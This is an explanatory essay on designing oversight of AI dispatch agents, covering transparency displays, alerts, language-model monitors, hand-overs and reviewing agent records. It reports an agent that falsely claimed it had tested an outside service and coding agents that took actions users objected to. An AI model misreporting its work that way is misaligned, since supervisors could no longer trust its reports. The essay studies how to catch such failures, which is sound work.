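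Suppose a load of yoghurt is waiting at a dairy in Breda, and the agent reassigns it from truck 12 to truck 31. The table shows what each level would add to the dispatcher's screen.

| Level | What the dispatcher sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan and state | Truck 31 will take the yoghurt to the supermarket in Tilburg instead of truck 12. Truck 12 is at a dock in Rotterdam. Truck 31 is empty in Breda. |
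| 2. Reasons | Truck 12 is running 50 minutes late, and the supermarket stops receiving goods at 4 p.m. Truck 31 is the nearest refrigerated truck whose driver has enough legal hours left. |
| 3. Forecast and uncertainty | Truck 31 should arrive at 3:20 p.m., and has a 95% chance of arriving by 4. Its next collection will probably start 20 minutes late. |

Each level can expose a different mistake. If the driver of truck 31 has just phoned from Eindhoven, the dispatcher can see from the first level that the agent has the wrong position for the truck. If the supermarket has agreed to stay open until six today, the dispatcher can see from the second level that the agent is using the wrong closing time. The third level shows when the next collection is at risk, which matters a great deal if it is a load of vaccines.

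The 2018 paper extends the model so that the person also gives information to the agent. In this example, the dispatcher would enter the new closing time, and the agent might then leave the load with truck 12.

### Understanding the agent

Some of the best evidence from professionals comes from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the display of a system that steers ships away from collisions. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display had four versions, which showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

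The navigators had better situational awareness with the more transparent displays, and their mental workload did not increase. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but with transparency it did not reduce how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasons. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution where people have to act quickly.

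If a dispatcher handles 400 assignments a day and spends an extra ten seconds on each to read the agent's reasons, the reading takes more than an hour a day. A carrier could avoid most of this delay by always showing the plan and letting the dispatcher open the reasons with a click.

The navigators' results may also be partly due to careful preparation. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developed the displays in workshops with five. An earlier review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that awareness improved in some studies, while others had mixed results that depended on the display design and how awareness was measured.

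### Catching bad advice

A dispatcher can fully understand an agent's plan and still approve a bad one. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested whether transparency helps people choose between plans. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

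Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues found that participants performed better as the agent's transparency increased. At the highest level, participants were best at both accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and neither their workload nor their response time went up. When Stowers and others repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen, participants again did best with the most information, but they took longer to respond.

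Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that one extra detail can undo the benefit of showing the agent's reasoning. Sixty people each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three half-hour missions. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, an agent suggested another route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Six of the 18 suggestions were wrong, and participants could recognise them using messages from headquarters, for example that a hazard had cleared. Participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer questions about the mission.

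One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. The table gives the average for each group of 20.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
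| Correct choices, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When the agent gave its reason, participants accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions. The reason probably gave them something definite to check. For example, a participant who read that the agent wanted to avoid fog could remember that headquarters had just reported clear skies. Most of the benefit disappeared when the message also included the age of the information. Wright and colleagues think this detail was ambiguous. Participants had to work out whether a four-hour-old report of fog still mattered, while a new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

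Workload and decision times did not differ clearly between the groups, but awareness did. The people who saw the age of the information noticed more of their surroundings than those who saw only the reason, yet they also trusted the agent more and accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. A carrier that tested a new dispatch screen by measuring dispatchers' awareness or asking whether they trusted the agent could therefore choose the wrong screen.

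In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the suggested route. Giving reasons now made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and people's performance depended more on individual traits, such as a tendency towards complacency. Adding the age of the information again seemed to make people less careful. A dispatcher whose screen already shows both trucks' positions, queues and driving hours may gain little from a sentence that repeats them.

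### Reasons that persuade

People may also take an explanation as a sign that the agent has done its work properly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time.

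For half of the missions, the screen also showed the software's calculation as bar charts, with a symbol for each factor it had counted, such as rain. If the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the charts. Participants had up to 25 seconds to find such a mistake.

With the charts, they accepted more of the good advice, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject more of the bad advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. They also became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

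Two measures from signal detection theory help to explain how people can become more accurate without catching more errors. Let H be the share of good advice that a person accepts and F the share of bad advice that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad, and a lower c means they are more inclined to agree. Suppose a dispatcher accepts 80% of good assignments and 40% of bad ones. When the screen also shows the agent's reasons, they accept 90% of the good ones and still 40% of the bad. Their sensitivity (d′) rises from 1.09 to 1.53 and c falls from −0.29 to −0.51, even though they accept bad assignments as often as before.

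Reasons can still be worth showing in that case. The dispatcher in the earlier review example needlessly changed 5% of good assignments, at a cost of €20 each. If seeing reasons reduced that to 2%, the carrier would save about 59 cents a load, even if the dispatcher caught no more errors. A vaccine carrier would benefit much less, because its largest losses come from errors that nobody catches.

The results may differ because participants had to find different kinds of mistakes. In the experiments by Mercado and colleagues and by Wright and colleagues, people had outside information that contradicted the agent. The students in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues had to audit a calculation. If this explanation is right, a reason such as "the customer closes at 4 p.m." should help a dispatcher who knows otherwise, while a chart of 15 weighted factors may look thorough without helping. This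 is a guess, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

Showing an agent's reasoning may help less when the agent is more reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff and others told participants beforehand how reliable the software was. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency helped participants reject bad advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable version. Participants may not have examined the more reliable version's reasons closely enough. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

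A language model adds another risk, because it can write a fluent reason that does not describe how it reached the decision. Participants in the inventory game by Baek and colleagues earned more when they read a language model's reasons and made the final decision themselves, but that result does not show how many wrong reasons persuaded them. For a truck assignment, the carrier could display the figures the planning software used, such as the closing time and the driver's remaining hours, and use the language model only to put them into words.

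### Showing uncertainty

If people read reasons less carefully when they trust an agent, a warning that the agent is unsure might make them look more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by showing about half of their participants a confidence label with each recommendation. Recommendations labelled "highly confident" were right 90% of the time and those labelled "somewhat confident" were right 60% of the time, and the participants knew both figures.

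The labels brought no overall benefit. When the software was only somewhat confident, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and they took longer and found the work harder. Also showing the calculation did not change this. The labels apparently made people more suspicious without making them better at finding mistakes.

A confidence label helps more when low confidence means that the advice is usually wrong. In McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and pilots who could see the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias. Some rejected all low-confidence advice. With two options, that strategy would succeed 75% of the time in the pilots' study but only 40% of the time with the students' "somewhat confident" software. A dispatch agent would rarely be wrong often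 enough to justify rejecting its advice automatically, so a label alone is unlikely to help much.

Showing what the agent is unsure about may be more useful. A dispatcher who reads "Arrival time uncertain: no recent data on the dock queue in Rotterdam" has a reason to phone the dock, which "78% confident" would not provide. The repeat of the Mercado experiment gives this some support, because participants performed best when the screen included uncertainty about conditions, though they responded more slowly.

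The age of the agent's data needs similar treatment. Hiding it would make a frozen position feed harder to notice, but the convoy experiment suggests that showing it as a bare number can backfire. The screen could also explain what the age means, for example that truck 12's position is 35 minutes old, so the truck could now be 40 kilometres away.

Any confidence figure also depends on the agent's data. If the position feed freezes and the agent doesn't detect it, the agent could report 95% confidence in an assignment based on where the trucks were an hour ago.

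### When the agent acts without asking

In the three experiments on bad advice, the person made the final decision. A supervisor's task is different because the agent has already acted and nobody is waiting for the supervisor's answer. A dispatcher, for example, has to notice the agent's decision, read the reason for it and intervene before the truck leaves.

An experiment with a robot that carried supplies for soldiers comes closer to supervising a logistics agent. The robot chose its own route and actions while participants watched for threats and monitored the robot on a display. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display showed its forecasts as well as its plan and reasons. Adding the forecasts did not increase participants' workload. Showing the robot's uncertainty as well brought no further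 improvement.

The gain in awareness can therefore extend to an agent that acts by itself. But the display had no controls for correcting the robot, so the experiment could not test whether people who understand an agent better also intervene better.

Schmitt, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, studied a planning agent that intervened while a person planned a mission for several vehicles. Explaining the interventions improved awareness and performance, with no clear change in trust. The result is encouraging for agents that take the initiative, but the person still did much of the planning and so had a reason to read the explanations.

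Evidence from nuclear power is more mixed. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson describe three experiments with licensed crews in full simulators. Crews benefited in the first two, where displays explained automation that controlled individual parts of the plant. The benefit was less clear in the third, where software took over whole procedures and had its own agent display. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude from this that transparency for a whole work system can change people's roles and teamwork, with effects that designers did not expect.

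People may also need a specific decision to check the information against. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared extra information with and without a recommendation. Participants seemed to study the information more closely without a recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when it came with one. A dispatcher would probably benefit more from a reason shown with the yoghurt's reassignment than from a general page about how the agent plans. The alerts determine whether the dispatcher sees that reason in time.

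### Letting supervisors change the goals

Even a clear explanation is frustrating if the dispatcher disagrees with the agent's priorities and cannot change them. Planning software usually scores each possible plan using a formula called its objective. The weights in the formula determine how much the software will sacrifice one goal to do better on another.

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues let people see and change the scheduling software's goals while it ran. Thirty students and researchers each supervised four unmanned vehicles in two 20-minute missions. The software could pursue five goals: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people could not change the goals, ten could choose one at a time, and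 ten could choose any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1, and most unselected goals had a weight of 0.05.

The three groups achieved about the same overall results, but the people who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups and felt more confident. The extra control did not increase anyone's measured workload, and at some points people who had it answered messages faster.

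Choosing a single goal was riskier. In the mission where orders changed every five minutes, the people limited to one goal at a time found the most targets during the first five minutes, when finding them was the top priority. But three people in this group destroyed targets when their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. People in this group also changed goals about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine them. Clare and colleagues think this switching made errors more likely.

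For a carrier, the most common conflict is between cost and punctuality. Suppose the software gives each truck a score and picks the lowest:

score = cost + r × minutes late

Here r is the price in euros that the carrier puts on each minute of delay. Truck 8 could deliver a load for €120 but would be 30 minutes late. Truck 22 would cost €160 and arrive on time.

| Price of a late minute | Score for truck 8 | Score for truck 22 | Choice |
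|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 150 | 160 | Truck 8 |
| €2 | 180 | 160 | Truck 22 |

The choice changes when each minute of delay is weighted at about €1.33 (€40 ÷ 30 minutes). A dispatcher may not know the right weight, but can probably say whether this customer would mind a half-hour delay enough to justify spending another €40.

Changing the weight can also affect loads the dispatcher wasn't thinking about. Suppose 50 other deliveries will each be ten minutes late, and preventing each delay would cost €15. With a weight of €1 per minute of lateness, the agent accepts the delays. At €2, it spends €750 to prevent them. A dispatcher who wants to help one impatient customer should therefore be able to change the weight for that customer alone, and to see the effect on the rest of the plan before confirming the change.

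An on/off switch like the one in the experiment would be too crude here. If cost had a weight of 0.05 and each late minute a weight of 1, the agent would pay up to €20 to save a minute, or €600 to make truck 8's delivery on time. A cap on the extra cost per load would limit this spending.

Giving people control over the weights also lets them pursue their own priorities. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions. The participants preferred the version that let them adjust the weights, but a version that didn't produced the best plans by the official measures. Some participants had taken account of risks that the instructions told them little about. At a carrier, a dispatcher who adjusts the weights might know something useful about a customer, or might just care more about avoiding angry phone calls than about saving the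 firm's money.

### "Why this truck and not that one?"

Dispatchers often want to know why the agent didn't make a particular choice they had in mind. A contrastive explanation answers this question by comparing the agent's decision with that one alternative, so it can leave out everything the two have in common.

If a dispatcher asks why the agent did not use truck 8, the software can find the answer in three steps:

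1. It puts the load on truck 8 and plans the other loads again around that choice.
2. If no workable plan exists, it names the limit that truck 8 would break, such as the driver's legal hours.
3. Otherwise, it shows what would change: "Truck 8 would save €40 but arrive 30 minutes late. No other load would change."

The second step is useful because the dispatcher may know the limit is wrong. Perhaps the driver took a break that nobody recorded and has another hour available. The third step gives the dispatcher a choice they can make without understanding how the software searches thousands of possible plans.

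When an operator dragged a task into the schedule, as in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the simulator that Clare and colleagues used could similarly show the current plan, the proposed plan and the operator's version side by side. Even so, some people found the software hard to follow. One could not see why it left tasks unassigned while vehicles appeared idle, and another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

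The first complaint is about why an assignment was missing, which a picture of the finished plan does not explain. The software would have to name the obstacle, such as too little fuel in the idle vehicle. The participants had only about 45 minutes of instruction and practice, and working dispatchers would know more about their trucks' limits.

Comparing single assignments won't tell a dispatcher everything they need to know about an agent. Berning's *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* tested two ways of explaining an air traffic agent's decisions with ten participants. A top-down approach worked better for questions about the agent's overall strategy, while a bottom-up approach was more useful for predicting its reasons for particular decisions. The test used only static traffic situations. At a dispatch desk, the comparison with truck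 8 may explain today's assignment, but to understand tomorrow's, the dispatcher also needs to know that the agent assigns a cost of €2 to every late minute.

Asking about a specific truck may also make dispatchers less likely to agree with whatever the agent proposes first, because they have to think of an alternative before asking. But if the position feed has frozen, the information about both trucks may be wrong.

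## Alerts, pauses and records that tell the supervisor when to look

Even a clear explanation can't help a dispatcher correct an assignment before the truck leaves if she opens it too late. Nobody can open all 400 assignments a day, so a firm has to decide which ones its dispatchers check and when. It can use four methods. An alert flags a problem while the agent keeps working. With scheduled pauses, the supervisor checks the agent at set times, even if nothing seems wrong. In a hand-over, the agent leaves a particular decision to a person and waits. A record lets somebody check afterwards what the agent did and why.

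| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Faults that somebody has taught the software to detect | New kinds of fault, and faults in the data behind the alert | False alarms, and less attention for everything else |
| Scheduled pause | Slow changes and faults that set off no alert | Anything that cannot wait for the next pause | The supervisor's time, even on good days |
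| Hand-over | Decisions that score as risky | Risky decisions that score as safe | Delay while the agent waits |
| Record | Repeated mistakes and their causes | The first loss, which has already happened | Hours of reading |

A firm will usually need more than one way to tell the supervisor when to look. If the feed of vehicle positions freezes, for example, no alert goes off and the agent passes no decisions to the supervisor. A dispatcher who phones three drivers at eleven every morning would probably discover the fault, and the record would show the next day which loads it affected.

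### Alerts for known faults

Alerts help most when there is a lot to watch. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked 22 novices, mostly students, to supervise simulated robots that followed winding paths across a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back. Each participant supervised three robots and six robots, in either order, with and without warning symbols in a list beside the map. The analysis excludes one participant who never intervened.

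When people supervised six robots, they reacted about two seconds sooner with warnings than without, and the median number of complete stops fell from two to none. With three robots, warnings made them react about one second sooner, but the number of stops did not clearly change. Faults occurred as often with three robots as with six, so six were harder to supervise because there were more places to look.

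The warnings also changed where people looked. In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back, and some felt they had lost track of the other robots. The researchers did not measure situational awareness. A dispatcher working down a list of late trucks could similarly fail to notice that six of them are waiting at the same dock. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which would make such a pattern easier to see.

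Most participants corrected drifting robots at once, although some robots would have recovered unaided. Late trucks often make up the time too, so if an alert goes off whenever a truck falls ten minutes behind, dispatchers may rearrange loads that would have arrived on time. One participant wanted to see how likely each robot was to correct itself. A carrier could estimate this for trucks from past trips on the same route.

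Each session lasted two and a half minutes and every warning was correct, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to alerts several hours into a shift, or what happens when an alert fails while everyone is watching the list.

### Monitors for choices nobody foresaw

A simple rule can flag a late truck, but it is much harder to write a rule that flags a reasonable-looking choice the supervisor would have wanted to know about, such as leaving a customer out of the forecast because some of the customer's data was incomplete. A second language model could check the agent's record for such choices.

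*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors of software agents. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw everything up to the objection and had to identify the decision the agent should have put to the user. In one session, the agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

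The eight monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision. Grouping related requests, actions and results beforehand improved seven of the eight scores, but the highest was still only 0.52. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors and found that the monitor had been given the relevant evidence every time, so more data would not have fixed these failures. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so models that reason for longer might do better.

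Monitors also raise false alarms. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 coding sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. The table applies the results to the carrier in the earlier review example, whose agent assigns 1,000 loads a day, 20 of them wrongly, and whose dispatcher catches half the errors they see. Nobody has tested these monitors on truck loads, so the last three columns are only an illustration.

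| Monitor | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Alerts a day | Errors among them | Net gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 842 | 19 | €1,674 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 306 | 12 | €1,568 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 168 | 11 | €1,752 |
| None: dispatcher reviews everything | – | – | 1,000 | 20 | €1,520 |

All three monitors do slightly better than reviewing every load, but worse than the simple check in the earlier example, which gained the firm €2,515. The monitor that finds the most errors is the riskiest choice. Only one in 45 of its alerts points to a real error, and a dispatcher who sees that many false alarms will probably start to skim. If they then catch only a quarter of the errors, the firm loses about €200 a day. With GLM-5.3 and the same share of errors caught, the firm would still gain about €670.

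### Take-over requests

A vehicle can also stop and send a take-over request, which asks a person whether to take control. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a student thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested such requests with 33 people. Participants watched videos from an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies. A drone flew about ten seconds ahead of it, and the drone's pictures appeared in a corner of the screen.

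In one mission, the vehicle stopped at each possible obstacle and the participant received a request to choose between taking over and letting it continue. In the other, it stopped briefly and drove on, and the participant could not intervene. With requests, people felt more responsible (3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.9) and rated the system as somewhat less reliable, while their mental workload stayed about the same. The difference in responsibility is hardly surprising, since people had something to decide only when they received requests. A fairer comparison would have included supervisors who received no requests but could stop the vehicle themselves.

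Some of the drone's pictures showed a parked truck or fallen logs blocking the way, although the vehicle's own camera, which was more up to date, correctly showed a clear path. Participants took over in 31.8% of these cases, compared with 7.6% when both views showed a clear path. Conflicting information therefore led to about 24 extra take-overs per 100 requests, all of them unnecessary. These caused no delay in the experiment, because the video ended as soon as the participant decided, but a carrier would lose time on each one.

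Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and one asked for the time difference to be shown on the screen, which Andersson and Othman recommend. Only three participants would have preferred to work without the drone's view. The others mostly liked it because it let them plan ahead. Dispatchers also often use sources of different ages, such as a port camera and a truck's last reported position, so showing the time difference would help them too.

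The analysis covered only clear paths, so it shows how often people took over unnecessarily but not whether requests help them deal with real obstacles. It also cannot show what happens when a vehicle fails to request help when it should.

### Handing over sensitive decisions

An agent can also sort decisions in advance, keeping the routine ones and passing the sensitive ones to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 people who each supervised two firefighting robots in a simulation. The researchers developed the sorting rules with the Rotterdam fire brigade and a survey of 54 people.

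The robots scored the moral sensitivity of each decision on a scale from 0 to 6. One decision was whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. When the temperature was above the safety threshold and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the formula was

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building collapses.

The more cautious robot referred any decision that scored above 3.5 to a human, and the more autonomous one referred only those above 5. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a score of about 4.2.

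| Minutes until collapse | Sensitivity | Cautious robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | 4.47 | Passes it on | Decides |
| 20 | 5.47 | Passes it on | Passes it on |

Participants could take back any decision. By the researchers' standard, they should have taken back those between 4.2 and 5 that the more autonomous robot kept, like the one at 40 minutes, but on average they took back only 27% of them. A firm that wants a person to make certain decisions should therefore have the agent pass them on, because supervisors might not take them back.

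The drawback of a low threshold is that people have more decisions to handle. The cautious robot passed 71% of its decisions to them, compared with 19% for the other robot. People had only slightly more control over the cautious robot on a combined measure (51 out of 100, compared with 47). Time pressure and difficulty keeping an overview were more often the weak point with the cautious robot.

A third of the participants saw no extra information about the robots' choices, a third saw how much each factor had added to the score, and a third saw what might happen under each option. Those who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions, particularly sensitive ones, but their overall control score did not clearly improve. A dispatcher might likewise respond more to "the clinic may have to cancel tomorrow's vaccinations" than to "deadline: +1.4 points".

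Only 53% of participants noticed that the two robots differed in how much they passed on. A dispatcher could easily miss a software update that raises the threshold, so the firm would have to announce it.

Most participants were young and well educated, and the decisions concerned lives, which made them morally sensitive in a way that few stock orders are. A logistics firm could instead score each decision by how much the firm would lose if the agent were wrong, and by whether anyone could still reverse it. Decisions about vaccine shipments would then go to a person, while the agent would handle most detergent orders.

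### Scheduled pauses

None of these experiments tested scheduled pauses by themselves, but some effects of such pauses can be calculated. If a supervisor checks every two hours, a fault that begins at a random moment will last an hour on average, and two hours at most, before the next check. Four ten-minute checks take up about 8% of an eight-hour shift.

The timing of checks matters as much as their number. If orders go out at six in the morning and the supplier accepts changes until noon, the supervisor has to check before noon to correct a mistake. Participants in the classroom inventory game gave guidance every four periods, so their guidance could also come too late.

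Pauses can also depend on how much the agent has done. Sun and colleagues built a system that, among other triggers, makes a coding agent review its work after ten tool uses or five minutes of activity, not counting time spent waiting for the user. Under such a rule, an agent that reassigns 200 loads during a storm would review its work more often than on a quiet afternoon.

In one of Sun and colleagues' five demonstrations, the agent reported that it had tested a connection to an outside service, but a review found that the test had reused a stored answer and never contacted the service. An agent that plans from an hour-old truck position makes much the same mistake. For a human supervisor, the equivalent of the review would be a prompt to compare a few truck positions with delivery scans or phone a driver. The agent in the study reviewed its own work, and Sun and colleagues ran each demonstration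 only once with the reviews and once without them. They did not test the timing of the reviews separately.

### Finding mistakes in the record

People miss a lot when they read a full record of what an agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that carries out tasks on the web and lists its steps as it goes.

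In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price when it could not find it. Only three people noticed. A stock-ordering agent that cannot find a delivery date could make a similar guess, which might be just as hard to spot among dozens of correct steps.

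The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But a flowchart shows little except the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

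In the third study, the researchers compared the full record alone with a version linked to the list of requirements and assumptions. With the linked list, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the list and 73% without it. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the list, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so the time and confidence estimates are uncertain.

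The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A carrier can partly avoid this problem by, for example, basing a tick next to "driver has enough legal hours" on the driver's time records rather than the agent's summary.

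Records are more useful for finding mistakes that recur. If 2% of orders contain the same error, someone who reads 50 random orders a week has a 64% chance of reading at least one faulty order in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. They still have to recognise the error, and the firm has already paid for the orders that went wrong.

### A screen for a port closure

The following screen is an untested illustration based on the earlier detergent warehouse example. On a Monday morning, the warehouse has 60 cases on the shelf, with 100 due that afternoon and 80 due the following Monday. The 80 cases are on a ship outside the port, which is closed by a strike. If the agent placed its usual order, the shelf would be empty from the evening of Wednesday 14 October, and the warehouse would lose 40 sales that week. So at six in the morning, the agent orders part of its stock by road.

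| Part of the screen | What the supervisor sees on Monday 5 October |
|---|---|
| Why this needs attention | The port has been closed since Saturday. 80 cases of detergent and stock of 14 other products are on a ship outside it. |
| What changed | The order is still 120 cases, but 80 will come by road from a second supplier and arrive next Monday. Extra cost: €80. |
| Main assumption | The port will reopen on Thursday 15 October. This comes from a port notice issued at 6 p.m. yesterday. The next notice is due at 8 a.m. |
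| If the assumption is wrong | If the port reopens this week, the road order was unnecessary. If it is still closed on 19 October, the shelf will be empty by the evening of the 20th. |
| Not confirmed | No gate scan shows that today's 100 cases left the port before it closed. Without them, the shelf will be empty by Wednesday evening. |
| What can still be undone | Both suppliers accept changes and cancellations until noon today. After that, both orders are final. |
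| Options | Keep the orders, change the split, enter a new reopening date, or mark today's delivery as missing. |

The port notice triggers one alert for all 15 products. Fifteen separate alerts could hide their shared cause. They could also focus the supervisor's attention on a list, as happened to the novices in the study by Bahodi and colleagues. A simple rule can match the notice to the ship, so the firm avoids the false alarms of a language-model monitor.

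The second row shows only the difference from the usual order because some Magentic-UI users found it hard to see what had changed when the agent revised its plan. The assumption has its own row because lists of assumptions helped people find errors faster. The lists also made people more confident when they were wrong, so a firm that tries this screen should plant some false reopening dates and count how many its supervisors catch.

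The age of the port notice matters for the same reason as the age of the drone's pictures in Andersson and Othman's thesis. Because showing the age alone backfired in the convoy experiment, the screen also gives the time of the next notice, so the supervisor knows when to check again.

The next row describes consequences because doing so led more people to take decisions back in the experiment by Verhagen and colleagues. The screen also shows the unconfirmed delivery because participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The delivery may be the most urgent item, since the shelf could be empty a week before the ship's delay has any effect.

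Some of those participants also wanted to do more than accept or reject the agent's proposal. If the eight o'clock notice gives a new date, the supervisor can enter it once, and the agent will recalculate the orders for all 15 products.

None of the experiments tested a deadline for undoing a decision. The closest evidence is that people left most of the sensitive decisions with the more autonomous robot, even though they could have taken them back at any time. A supervisor might likewise miss the noon deadline without opening the screen, so the system phones them if they haven't opened it by eleven. The road order adds €80, so the firm can let the orders stand if nobody answers. If it added €8,000, the agent should hand the decision to the supervisor at six and wait.
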